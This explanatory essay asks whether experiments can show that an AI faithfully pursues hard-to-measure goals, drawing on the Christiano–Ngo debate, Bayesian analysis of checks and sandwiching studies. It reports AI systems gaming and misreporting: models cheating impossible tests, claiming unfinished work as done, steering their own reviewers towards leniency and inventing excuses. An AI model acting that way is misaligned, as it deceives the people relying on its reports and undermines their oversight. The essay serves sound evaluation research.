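# Can an experiment show that an AI faithfully pursues a goal nobody can easily measure?

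## Why testing a hard-to-measure goal seems to require measuring it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Part of the work is testing whether a finished system pursues the goal its developers gave it. This is routine for some goals, such as winning at chess, where anyone can see whether the program won. A goal is hard to measure when the people who set it cannot check cheaply, quickly or reliably whether it has been achieved. Much of what people want from AI systems is hard to measure, including good advice, fair summaries of uncertain evidence, and honest accounts of the system's own work.

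Suppose a foundation gives an AI system sixty papers on whether a reading programme helps schoolchildren, and asks whether the main conclusion of that research is sound. The system returns a ten-page report. The foundation wants to know what the evidence supports, but it has only the report to go on, and a well-written report can be wrong. For example, twenty of the sixty papers might rest on one data set, and so should count for far less than twenty independent studies. A report that overlooks this will read as well as one that accounts for it, or better, because its conclusion is firmer. A system pursues the goal faithfully if it acts to get the answer right, even where nobody could tell the difference. Apparent-success seeking is acting to make the report look right, even when that means getting the answer wrong.

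The worry that a system might do the latter comes from how developers train it. In outline, a model produces an answer, a person or another program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers repeat this many thousands of times, so the score has to be quick and easy to produce. For the foundation's report, it might be a reader's mark out of ten after a quarter of an hour. That mark is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the goal. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay on how trial and error breaks down, compares training on human feedback to a software executive's scheme of paying staff for fewer error messages. Staff fix some real faults, but they also keep others off the manager's dashboard, so nobody sees or repairs them.

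Testing how good a proxy is requires something better to compare it with. The foundation could hire three specialists to obtain the raw data, redo the analyses and argue until they agree, then count how often the quick readers had preferred a report that the specialists reject. The specialists' verdict would be the reference standard, meaning the best available check, which people use to judge less thorough ones. A reference standard can also be wrong, and for some goals it is not clear that one exists.

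### Trial and error favours what people can measure

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the concern its best-known form in *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether a vote for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants has to understand the problem, because trial and error won't settle it. Christiano lists similar pairs, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or raising people's reported life satisfaction and helping them live well. The measurable goal in each pair is already easier to pursue. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap because it can search through a huge number of strategies, and the proxies people build to harness that power eventually diverge from what they care about. Clarke (2020),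 in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, makes explicit that machine learning favors measurable goals only as long as nobody has a satisfactory technical method for making AI systems try to do what people want. A later essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, offers a related rule of thumb that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The rule doesn't address what a model learns when developers train it on a proxy for the task, which is where the dispute over testing begins.

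### What a system learns from a stand-in

In 2021 Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, published a sceptical post on the risks of narrow, non-agentic AI and debated it with Christiano in the comments. Ngo argued that developers can hardly train a system directly on tasks that take years to produce results, because training needs a great many results. Instead, they will train it on a wide range of short tasks, each with its own instruction, and rely on the habit of following instructions to carry over to longer and vaguer tasks. Similarly, a person given a task in an unfamiliar field quickly learns its concepts, including those that are hard to measure, and aims at them. Ngo argued that a system that had learnt to follow instructions would have no strong bias towards measurable goals, because an instruction can also name a goal that is hard to measure.

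Ngo also had a reason to expect this lesson rather than a worse one. During training, the system sees the instruction but need not see the score, which shapes it from outside, much as evolution shaped humans who had no concept of reproductive fitness. Its goals should therefore form around what people ask for. Ngo acknowledged that this argument is weaker wherever the system can fool its raters, because aiming to look successful would then score higher than aiming to succeed. But he thought the system would not be very good at fooling anyone for most of training.

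Christiano replied that "do what the instruction-giver would rate highly" is an equally natural reading of the same training data, and probably one that scores better. If a reader at the foundation has a weakness for confident prose, training pushes the model slightly towards her taste each time she marks a careful, correct report below a confident, mistaken one. A model that followed instructions and ignored what raters reward would score lower on those reports. Christiano added that models already seemed to respond to quirks in how people labelled and evaluated their work. *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, a later comment that summarises the discussion, describes a failure in which developers give feedback about some goal X and the model learns to "do things that look to humans like you are achieving X".

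In the same comment as his argument about instructions, Ngo distinguished two types of measurement. Type one measurements, such as the mark the reader gives after fifteen minutes, are cheap enough to use as feedback in training. Type two measurements, such as the specialists' re-analysis, are too expensive for that but can be used to judge a finished system, before or after its release. They cover far more of what people care about. Ngo expected the world to spend several orders of magnitude more on evaluating one deployed system than on any one training example, perhaps enough to support whole academic disciplines with thousands of people. He argued that a system wouldn't game type two measurements, because it would never have been trained on them. On this argument, a model that had learnt to impress quick readers would have had no practice at fooling specialists with the raw data, and they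 would catch it.

A third commenter, jon_crescent, restated the disagreement as a question of whether type two feedback is closer to type one feedback or to the true goal. If the specialists share most of the quick readers' blind spots, a model that pleases the readers will also please the specialists, and the foundation will learn very little from its passing the audit. If the specialists' judgments are accurate and differ a good deal from the readers', passing is some evidence that the model pursues the true goal. In favour of a wide gap, jon_crescent guessed that type two feedback could be something like 1,000 to 10,000 times more expensive, because an evaluator needs it once while training needs it repeatedly. That guess is useful for budgeting, but spending more on feedback does not by itself bring it closer to the true goal. Three specialists could spend a month on the report and still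 share the quick readers' fondness for confident prose.

Christiano expected the gap to be small, and to shrink. Type two measurement is by definition the developers' best estimate of what they care about, so when they try several training methods and keep the one with the best results, they will select on type two measurement. (A check becomes less reliable when used this way, as researchers on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog concede of any approach that relies on the same set of tests many times.) He thought that even slow feedback might be plentiful, and ten thousand historical examples of one-year plans seemed realistic to him. And if training already works for horizons from one second to one month, about six orders of magnitude, then getting from a month to two years takes roughly one more. Ngo considered selection by long-run results a very weak force because it is so slow. He said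 that nearly all the optimising people do comes from deliberate design and from trial and error over days or weeks. He also pointed out that the more the evaluation differs from the training, the fewer motives would do well on both and still fail the people who set the goal.

An important part of Christiano's view was that developers can neither train for the good outcome nor evaluate which training techniques produce it, because the bad outcomes also lead to behaviour that looks good, even over long periods. He offered a deliberately generous case in which type one feedback is people's evaluation after a week, type two is their evaluation after a year, and the true goal is their evaluation after a hundred years. Even in that case, he saw a significant probability of ending up with systems that work on the one-year horizon but do not keep working beyond it.

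Ngo and Christiano ended closer to agreement than they began. Ngo said he was much more sympathetic to the argument now that he understood it, but complained that it relied heavily on an unexamined notion of "natural" generalisation. Christiano was not sure that any big quantitative disagreement remained. When he argued with pessimists, he put the chance of a benign generalisation, if people really try for one, at no less than 25 or 50 per cent. When he argued with optimists, he put it at no more than 50 or 75 per cent.

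Both men were reasoning about systems that did not yet exist, and neither had experimental evidence. Some is now available in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which collects figures that two developers published about their own models. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. So trained models do sometimes put looking successful ahead of succeeding, as one would expect from Christiano's side of the argument. However, the testers could produce these figures only because they had a reference standard: they knew that the tasks were impossible. We cannot learn from such figures how often the same models do something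 similar on the foundation's sort of question.

### The circularity argument

Christiano's remark about evaluation generalises into an argument against any experiment of this type. Nobody in the exchange laid out the steps, but they are roughly as follows.

1. A system that pursues a goal faithfully and a system that seeks apparent success behave differently only in cases where achieving the goal and appearing to achieve it come apart.
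2. To tell the two apart by their behaviour, a tester must therefore find such cases and determine whether the system achieved the goal in them.
3. To determine whether a system achieved a goal is to measure the goal.
4. A hard-to-measure goal is one that the tester cannot measure.
5. Therefore no tester can tell from a system's behaviour whether it pursues a hard-to-measure goal faithfully.

Suppose the foundation claims that its system reports the evidence faithfully and offers an experiment as proof. If the experimenters could check the reports, the goal they tested was measurable, so the result concerns a different goal from the one in question. If they could not check them, they have shown only that the reports look good. Bowkis and colleagues make a narrower version of this point about training a model on an easy task in the hope that its skill carries over to a hard one. They note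 that no one can directly measure whether the skill carried over without being able to evaluate performance on the hard task.

The first premise doesn't specify to whom the result appears successful. A report can look right to someone reading quickly and plainly wrong to specialists, who can see the gap between appearance and achievement. The argument works only if the report misleads the tester. It often does, but that depends on the particular tester and report, and one can do something about it, for instance by hiring a different tester. However, Christiano's point about selection is that each new audience gives a system something new to aim at, namely looking good to that audience.

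The step to determining whether the system achieved the goal is also somewhat weak. A tester who catches a system contradicting itself has learnt something without knowing which answer was right, and a tester who can examine a model's internal computations has evidence besides its behaviour. But the main problem is the fourth premise, which changes "hard" to "cannot". It also changes who does the measuring. A hard-to-measure goal is defined by what the people who set it can easily measure, but the premise is about the tester, who may be someone else with more money, more time or better training.

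### Five senses of "hard to measure"

People call a goal hard to measure for at least five different reasons, and the argument fares differently with each.

Often the check is possible but costly. A team could redo the analyses in all sixty papers in half a year. In such cases the argument is wrong to treat testing like training, because testing needs far fewer checks. Suppose a reader's mark costs 20 dollars and training needs 100,000 marks, for a total of 2 million dollars. At the low end of jon_crescent's guess, a specialist check costs 1,000 times as much, or 20,000 dollars. Checking every training example would then cost 2 billion dollars, while checking fifty reports from the finished system would cost 1 million. The check is too expensive for training but affordable for a test, as one would expect from Ngo's distinction between type one and type two. The remaining uncertainty comes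 from checking only a sample of fifty reports.

Other checks are *slow*. A large trial of the reading programme may settle the question in eight years. The delay is also a practical difficulty, and an awkward one, because by then the foundation will have replaced the system whose judgement the trial was meant to check. Testers can sometimes avoid the wait by using questions that were open when the papers came out and have since been settled. Slowness becomes more than a practical difficulty, and the argument applies, when the wait is too long for any decision and there is no similar past case to use, as in Christiano's hundred-year case.

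Other goals are hard to measure because they need *rare expertise*. The foundation's staff cannot tell a sound statistical correction from an unsound one, but the foundation can pay people who can. The argument fails here because the people who test for a goal need not be the people who set it. It fails as long as somebody can judge the system's work better than the system can. Bowkis and colleagues expect that to end in some fields, when AI systems begin to rely on arguments that no human can follow. The argument would then hold in those fields, because the foundation could not hire anyone able to judge the work.

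A goal may also be *contested or undefined*. Suppose the specialists agree on every number in the sixty papers but disagree on whether the conclusion is "sound", because some accept evidence from schools that chose to join the programme and others want randomised trials only. Paying for more specialists would not settle the disagreement. The argument holds in full for the goal as the foundation worded it, but the wording is at fault. If no fact settles whether the conclusion is sound, the system has nothing to be faithful to, so the test has not failed to detect anything. The foundation can define "sound", which turns the problem into one of cost, time or expertise, but the definition is itself a proxy and might leave out what the foundation originally cared about. Christiano evidently thought that the largest goals are undefined in this way. In his reply to jon_crescent, he wrote that what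 people really want is something "that we basically can't even define cleanly".

The last sense covers goals that are *impossible to check without danger, or without the system influencing the check*. Bowkis and colleagues take their main example of danger from AI safety itself. To learn directly whether an advanced AI would do serious harm when it had the chance, someone would have to give it the chance, and a wrong guess could be catastrophic. Influence can be more ordinary. If the foundation's specialists use a summary written by the system to choose which papers to re-analyse, the system has influenced its own audit, and a larger audit using the same summary is no more independent. In his 2019 discussion with readers, Christiano considered systems that compromise the sensors people use to watch them, though he thought developers would probably avoid such overt failures for a long time.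 For goals of this sort, the argument applies in full to any direct test, because spending more money or time on the check doesn't make it safe or independent. A tester can sometimes remove the influence, for example by keeping the summary from the specialists, which leaves a goal that is less expensive to check, but the danger is harder to remove.

When a goal is expensive to measure, the argument shows only that testing it takes a large budget. Goals that are slow to measure or need rare expertise pose a similar practical problem, until the wait becomes too long or there aren't enough experts. When people disagree about what a goal means, the argument holds until someone settles the definition. The argument has its full force only when checking the goal is dangerous or the system can influence the check, though it is meant to apply to every hard-to-measure goal.

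### Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria of success on which experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks have no such criteria, and reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people easily recognise a picture of a bus, even though they cannot specify exactly what makes it one. The paper calls the others hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". One of its examples of a fuzzy task is reaching a conclusion about the implications of a research paper. Answering the foundation's question requires doing this sixty times and combining the results.

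The word "systematically" matters in the definition because averaging more readers' marks does not remove an error they all share. Let a report's true quality be *q*, and let each reader's mark be *q* plus a shared error *b* plus a personal error with mean zero and variance σ². If the personal errors are independent, the average of *n* marks has variance σ²/*n*, so as *n* grows it approaches *q* + *b* rather than *q*. Training a model on such marks makes the problem worse, because it rewards mistakes that readers do not notice. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors left in AI-written research will for this reason concentrate among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect AI systems to make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers have no practice in spotting, and to produce so much work that reviewers hurry.

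When a reviewer combines ten papers, each may be correct within its stated uncertainty, yet all ten may depend on one assumption that nobody has examined. If she treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence, she will be far too confident, even though no single paper contains an error. A shared assumption is harder to trace than a shared data set, like the one the foundation's twenty papers used, because a careful reader can look up where the data came from.

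This category overlaps with several of the five senses. The missing criteria place a task with the contested goals. The flawed judgement could place it under almost any of the senses, depending on whose judgement it is, and the definition specifies only that it is human. Bowkis and colleagues in effect concede the point when they propose experiments on "relative" hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which a specialist can supervise and a layperson cannot. Those are cases of rare expertise, so the circularity argument doesn't apply to them. It does apply to their historical example, in which there were no better-qualified experts to consult. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, and they gave the idea up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. In retrospect the question was a slow one, but a physicist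 in 1880 could not have distinguished it from an uncheckable one. A tester today who faces a question on which all the experts agree is no better able to tell which kind she has.

Physics corrected its mistake about the aether because people kept doing experiments and the mistake hurt nobody in the decades it lasted. Bowkis and colleagues argue that research on AI safety cannot count on this, because an overly optimistic verdict can lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. The same request can therefore be hard to measure in different senses, depending on its subject. If the sixty papers concern a reading programme, the foundation mostly faces cost, delay and the need for specialists, plus some argument over what "sound" means. If they concern whether the next generation of AI systems is safe to release, nobody should run the decisive check, and a tester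 who has found the system being tested faithful about reading programmes must still assume that it will be faithful about this.

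## Stating the claim so that a test could count against it

Suppose the supplier of the foundation's system claims that the system "pursues the goal of reporting what the evidence supports". It is hard to think of a report that would prove the supplier wrong, because the supplier can credit a correct report to the system's pursuit of the goal and say of an incorrect one that the question was difficult and the system did its best. Since no test can count against a claim that fits every outcome, the foundation first has to say what else could explain the reports it gets, and when those other explanations would lead it to expect different reports.

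The two alternatives to faithful pursuit here are apparent-success seeking and inability, where the system tries to get the answer right but fails because the task is too hard for it.

If the sixty papers rest on sixty separate data sets, and nearly all of them find that the reading programme helps, a faithful and able system will report that the conclusion is sound. An apparent-success seeker will report the same, because the correct answer is also the one a quick reader will like. So will a well-meaning system that can't recognise shared data sets, because there are none here to miss. The foundation could run a hundred such cases without learning which of these systems it had bought.

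Now suppose twenty of the papers use one data set under several names, with the details in appendices. A faithful and able system traces the data, gives the twenty papers far less weight, and writes a more hesitant report. An apparent-success seeker writes the firm report. It may have skipped the appendices because no quick reader would notice, or found the overlap and mentioned it only in a vague line about limitations. An unable system reads the appendices, fails to see that the names refer to the same pupils, and also writes the firm report. The two bad reports could match word for word, but the problems behind them need different remedies. Greater ability might fix the unable system's reports, but it might only make the apparent-success seeker's bad reports more convincing.

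The supplier would do better to make a claim that a test could prove wrong, such as that the system reports a shared data set about as often when it expects only a quick reader as when it expects specialists. If the system pursues the goal faithfully, the two rates should be equal and high. If it lacks the ability, they should be equal and low. If it seeks apparent success, the rate should drop when it expects only the quick reader.

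### What a passed check is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result if the one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on faithful pursuit after a passed check are

odds before × P(pass | faithful pursuit) / P(pass | apparent-success seeking).

Suppose a quick reader approves 95 per cent of the reports that a faithful system writes, and also 95 per cent of those that an apparent-success seeker writes. Each approval then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.95 = 1. The ratio for a thousand approvals is the product of these, which is still 1, so the foundation should be exactly as confident after all thousand as it was before the first.

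Now suppose specialists trace where the data in each paper came from, and that 95 per cent of faithful reports pass this deeper check but only 60 per cent of merely good-looking ones do. One pass has a ratio of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, which is weak evidence. Multiplying the ratios for ten independent passes gives about 99 to 1 in favour of faithfulness. If the foundation began with even odds, it should now be about 99 per cent confident, and if it began at ten to one against, about 91 per cent.

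In this example, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. A faithful report fails 5 per cent of the time and a merely good-looking one 40 per cent, so each failure favours apparent-success seeking by 8 to 1. Nine passes and one failure still favour faithfulness by about 8 to 1, but eight passes and two failures slightly favour apparent-success seeking, even though eight out of ten sounds like a good result. It is better to do this calculation before the test, when nobody has a result to defend.

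The 99 to 1 ratio depends heavily on the assumption that merely good-looking reports pass the specialists 60 per cent of the time. If they pass 90 per cent of the time, ten passes favour faithfulness by only 1.7 to 1. The foundation can estimate the pass rate by commissioning some reports written purely to please a quick reader and counting how many pass the specialists. The ratio also depends on the ten checks being independent. If all ten reports concern the same sixty papers, the system may have got one thing right and repeated it, in which case ten passes are little more evidence than one.

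An unable system's work can also be "merely good-looking", so ten passes count against inability too, provided that such a system's reports pass at a similar rate. However, the calculation assumes that an apparent-success seeker behaves the same way whatever check it expects. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes AIs that "only try to perform well in ways that can be checked". If an AI of this kind knows that specialists will trace the data, it will trace the data itself and pass as often as a faithful one, so the ratio goes back to 1.

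So an experiment is useful mainly if it includes checks on which rival explanations of the AI's behaviour predict different results. Adding more ordinary cases won't help. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes a medical classifier that learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. Its answers looked correct on images like those in its training data, and seeing the problem would require testing it on X-rays from a different hospital.

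### Greenblatt's account of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He calls what he saw "apparent-success-seeking". The models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. They tended to skip the harder parts of a task, especially where a gap would not be obvious.

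In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to run asynchronously, so that a user could interrupt it at various points. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It implemented no interruptions and did no testing. In its summary, it described keeping the old functions as an "additive approach" that preserved backward compatibility. The existing tests passed because the code they exercised had not changed, so the job was a success by that measure.

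Greenblatt also used separate copies of the AI as reviewers. They assessed the work reasonably well in straightforward cases, particularly when he told them not to trust the existing write-ups. But when the working AI launched its own reviewers, it sometimes gave them instructions that led to more lenient reviews. Reviewers also believed some write-ups that claimed things the AI hadn't achieved, occasionally even when he had told them to look for that exact form of cheating. They were much more likely to miss it without that instruction. The quality scores were a surprisingly poor measure of real progress, partly because the AI accomplished less but appeared to do better in runs where it cheated and overstated its work.

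A check like that can be worse than useless. If, to use invented numbers, an AI reviewer passes 80 per cent of honest runs and 90 per cent of cheating ones, each pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.89 for honesty over cheating, and ten passes favour cheating by about 3 to 1. A foundation that had such a reviewer grade the system's reports, and was reassured by high grades, would be mistaking evidence of cheating for evidence of honesty. Greenblatt got some benefit from reviewers and prompts that he tailored to particular problems. He estimates that they resolved about 80 per cent of one problem and 50 per cent of a related one, but he doubts that a general-purpose version would have done as well.

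These are one user's impressions, supplemented by what he heard from others, and he did not count outcomes in a controlled comparison. He says his usage was also unusual, because he often ran the models unsupervised for long periods on very hard tasks whose results were difficult to check. He expects much less of this behaviour when someone works closely with the model on ordinary software. On some sets of tasks he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time, but he doesn't know how far that figure applies to other work.

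Greenblatt also says that for many of his examples it isn't clear how much was misalignment and how much was lack of ability. In the discussion that followed, he placed current systems "somewhere in between". He suspects that the misaligned part comes mostly from a jumble of habits that scored well in training, without any deliberate plan to deceive. Such habits still count as apparent-success seeking, because it doesn't require a plan to deceive.

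His forecasts are more optimistic than the title of his post. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to usefulness, and about a 45 per cent chance that it would be virtually eliminated. Both forecasts are for tasks that are about as difficult to check as his were, and as hard for the models of April 2027 as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks that are *very* difficult to check, where experts often disagree and a quick human review achieves little. The foundation's question about sixty papers could easily be such a task.

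### Replies and newer models

An employee of an AI company, who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned", partly conceded the point in the replies to Greenblatt on the LessWrong forum. The employee had known of the behaviour but now believed it was more common than they had thought and that they had probably underestimated its importance. They also thought Greenblatt's way of working brought it out more reliably than most uses. Their main objection was that the models follow simple learned habits and do not strategically conceal their mistakes, which makes the problem easier to detect than the failures many people had feared. Greenblatt agreed with much of this.

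Days after the post, Anthropic released Opus 4.7. In *Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the model "devises ways to verify its own outputs before reporting back", and quoted a customer who said that it reports missing data instead of filling the gap with something plausible. One commenter reported an improvement in their own use, especially that the model less often completed only part of a task. Anthropic claimed that the next version, Opus 4.8, was around four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude Opus 4.8 just launched* (2026).

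Other observations are less encouraging. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. A user who had worked extensively with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models found the problem much worse in Claude. Among OpenAI's versions, the user thought GPT-5.2 was an improvement, 5.3 much worse, 5.4 a bit better and 5.5 worse again. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's documentation, lists "signs of misalignment in pursuit of task completion" in Mythos 5.1.

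These reports don't settle Greenblatt's forecasts, which run until April 2027. Most of the measured improvements concern code, where flaws are comparatively easy to find, and he expected the easily noticed forms to improve first. He also warned that a fixed set of tasks gives a misleading picture of progress. The behaviour shows up most on tasks near the limit of what a model can do, and that limit rises as models improve. If Opus 4.5 struggled with sixty papers and a later model finds them easy, the later model may still behave badly on six hundred. A fair comparison would need to give each model tasks near its own limit.

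### Separating "cannot" from "does not try"

A reader on Redwood Research's blog asked Greenblatt how he tells a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately. Several tests help distinguish the two.

The simplest test is to ask the model whether it finished. Greenblatt found that when he asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the model typically answered right away that it had not. In another case, an AI reported that it had set up some new machines, even though the setup script had returned errors. When he asked later, it could say that the script had failed. Inability is a poor explanation for the earlier claim of success, because the AI had the information and needed no special skill to report it. The foundation could similarly ask, after the report arrives, "Did you trace the data behind every paper?"

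The foundation should ask the question after both complete and incomplete reports. Greenblatt noticed that a request to look for issues can itself act as a hint that there are some, and on one occasion an AI kept asking him where the issue was when none existed. If the model says "no, not every paper" as often after complete reports as after incomplete ones, its answer is no evidence that a report is incomplete. An admission also shows only that the model can recognise the gap once someone points to it, not that it was aware of the gap while writing. Greenblatt doubted that Opus 4.5 understood its own workings well enough for its explanations of its motives to mean much.

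When an AI is asked whether it finished a task, a yes is weaker evidence than an admission that it didn't, because a system that sincerely believes it finished and one that is covering up will both say yes. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist quoted by another commenter, reached a point where Claude found no more errors when he asked it to double-check. He then discovered that it had dropped one component of an uncertainty band on a plot because it judged the variations too large, and had smoothed the curve to make it look nice. In a starker case, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had never started a subtask. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model made up technical details and said that checking would cause further delay. A participant in the discussion cites this case from a document Anthropic published with Opus 4.7. The document draws its cases from different versions of the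 model, so this one may not involve the final version. Anthropic says elsewhere that attempts at concealment were very rare in earlier versions and that it saw no clear cases in the final one.

An experiment can also separate the explanations by varying what the system has to gain or lose while keeping the work the same. The foundation tells the system in some runs that a busy reader will spend fifteen minutes on its report, and in others that specialists will redo the analyses. If the system reports the shared data set in 40 per cent of the runs with the busy reader and 80 per cent of the runs with specialists, inability can't explain the difference, because the system was equally able in both. A commenter who runs a software security company describes doing something similar by giving the AI a strong impression that the company can check every aspect of its work afterwards.

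The wording has to change the system's incentive without helping it find the answer. "Specialists will check whether any papers share data" also tells the system what to look for, which would help even a system that was already trying hard but hadn't thought to check for shared data. Either both groups of runs should include that reminder or neither should. A null result is also hard to interpret, because if the rate stays at 40 per cent, the system may be unable to do better, or it may not have believed that specialists would check.

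*Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* (2026) describes a test that sets what a grader wants against what OpenAI's leadership wants, on matters as trivial as quotation marks. According to a reader's comment on the work, GPT-5.5 leaned towards the grader, with caveats. The foundation could tell its system in some runs that the reader likes firm conclusions and in others that the reader likes cautious ones. The reader's taste doesn't change what the sixty papers show, so a faithful system should reach the same conclusion either way, even if the wording differs.

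An experiment can also vary the instructions, and Greenblatt informally tried several variations. Telling Opus 4.5 to be thorough and not to stop early often had no effect. A checklist helped somewhat, and requiring a separate reviewer helped further. When he required the model to state that it had completed the checklist before it could exit, the statement was sometimes false. When a reviewer pointed to missing work, the model cited time constraints that did not exist. If a system does the missing part after a second, firmer request that contains no new information, it was able to do it the first time. If it still fails after many such requests, it is more likely to be unable to do the work, though a stubborn habit could produce the same result.

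Finding that a system lacks ability rather than effort shouldn't be very reassuring. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, suggested in the same discussion that inability might be the more serious safety problem. People can notice a lack of effort even on fairly easy tasks. Once developers have trained that away, a system might try hard at difficult questions and still give wrong answers that neither people nor the system can recognize as wrong.

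### Matching tasks for difficulty

The original question was whether a system pursues a hard-to-measure goal *as faithfully as a measurable one*, but comparing its scores on the two can't settle that. Suppose the foundation's system gets 90 per cent of a set of statistics problems right but only 60 per cent of its evidence reviews. The reviews may be harder. They are probably also longer, which matters even if they are no harder, because Opus 4.5 tended to declare itself finished as it approached the limit on how much text it could take in. A short statistics problem would never reach that limit. Developers can also train a system more easily on problems that a program can mark, so it may have had more practice at the statistics problems.

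Equal scores would also be inconclusive. If the reviews happened to be easier for the system than the statistics problems, it could score 80 per cent on both while putting considerably less effort into the reviews.

A task can look impossible to check because it is too difficult for the models being tested. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving one research-reproduction task to twelve models spanning three years. The earliest models fell so far short that even a good check would have found nothing in their work to score. A tester at the time might well have called the task "unverifiable", when the actual problem was the models' lack of ability.

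Matching tasks by how long they take a person is a start, but tasks that are hard for people may be easy for a model, and vice versa. Matching them by the system's own performance when it has strong reason to try is better. The foundation could tell the system that specialists will check everything, and keep pairs of measurable and hard-to-measure tasks on which it then does equally well, say 80 per cent on each. It could then run fresh tasks of the same kinds with the system expecting only a quick look. If the system now scores 78 per cent on the measurable tasks and 55 per cent on the others, its score has fallen by 2 points on the first set and 25 on the second. Neither kind of task has become harder, so difficulty alone does not explain the gap.

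Difficulty can be mistaken for apparent-success seeking, but it may also cause it. Greenblatt saw far more cheating on tasks that were both very hard and had no clean way for a program to grade them. Because these features occurred together, we can't tell from his observations how much each contributed. To separate their effects, a tester would need all four combinations of difficulty and ease of checking, including easy tasks that are hard to check and hard tasks that are easy to check. For the two combinations that are hard to check, someone would still have to find out whether the work was any good.

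## Using tasks whose answers someone else knows

The most common way around the circularity argument is to pick tasks that the experiment's supervisor cannot check but someone else can, and to keep that person's answers hidden until the end. For example, the foundation could give the sixty papers and the system's report to a staff member who knows little statistics, while three specialists who have already redone the analyses keep their verdict to themselves.

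### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed such a design in 2021. It is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a procedure for studying scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems that keep working when the systems know more than their supervisors. The procedure runs roughly as follows.

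1. The experimenter chooses a task at which the model could do better than a typical person but not as well as an expert.
2. She recruits non-experts who understand what the task asks for and will make an honest effort, but who lack the knowledge to do it or to judge the model's attempts.
3. The non-experts question, instruct or retrain the model until they are convinced that it does the task reliably. They may not ask the experts or read anything the experts have written.
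4. The experts examine the model's work and compare it with what the same model produces under their own careful supervision.
5. The experimenter revises the method of supervision and starts again, until she can say whether any method of that kind works, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do.

Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The model had taken in far more medical research than any one doctor, along with much debunked research and uninformed online chatter. The experiment would test whether people with no medical training could get only appropriate advice from it, without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. They might ask the same question in many ways and accept only answers that stay the same and come with reasonable evidence. That might not work, but doctors would check the advice at the end of the experiment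 and find out.

The ban on expert help matters because if the foundation's staff member could look at the specialists' notes, her success would show only that the notes are useful. The aim is to find a method that people can apply correctly on the first try, when there are no specialists to correct them.

A sandwiching experiment tests a method of supervising a model, but the foundation wants to know whether the system itself faithfully pursues its goal. Bowman and colleagues count a model as misaligned on a task if it does badly when simply asked but would do well after some modest intervention, such as a little further training. A model can meet that definition because it seeks apparent success or because it has misunderstood the request. To test the system itself, the foundation would again vary whether the system expects the staff member or the specialists to read its reports. The specialists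 would then mark all the reports without knowing which readers the system had expected.

### The first test

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of the procedure, mainly to see whether suitable tasks existed. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU comes largely from practice exams for school, university and professional students, and many of its questions need specialised knowledge. QuALITY asks about stories of about 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they could not finish the story, but the model had the whole text. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Participants could question it freely but could not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts.

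Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | MMLU | QuALITY with time limit |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
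| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On both MMLU and QuALITY, one person working with the model scored about ten points higher than the best version of the model alone. That closes 40 per cent of the gap to the expert estimate on MMLU and 37 per cent on QuALITY, although the MMLU estimate is a guess at what a committee of experts would score.

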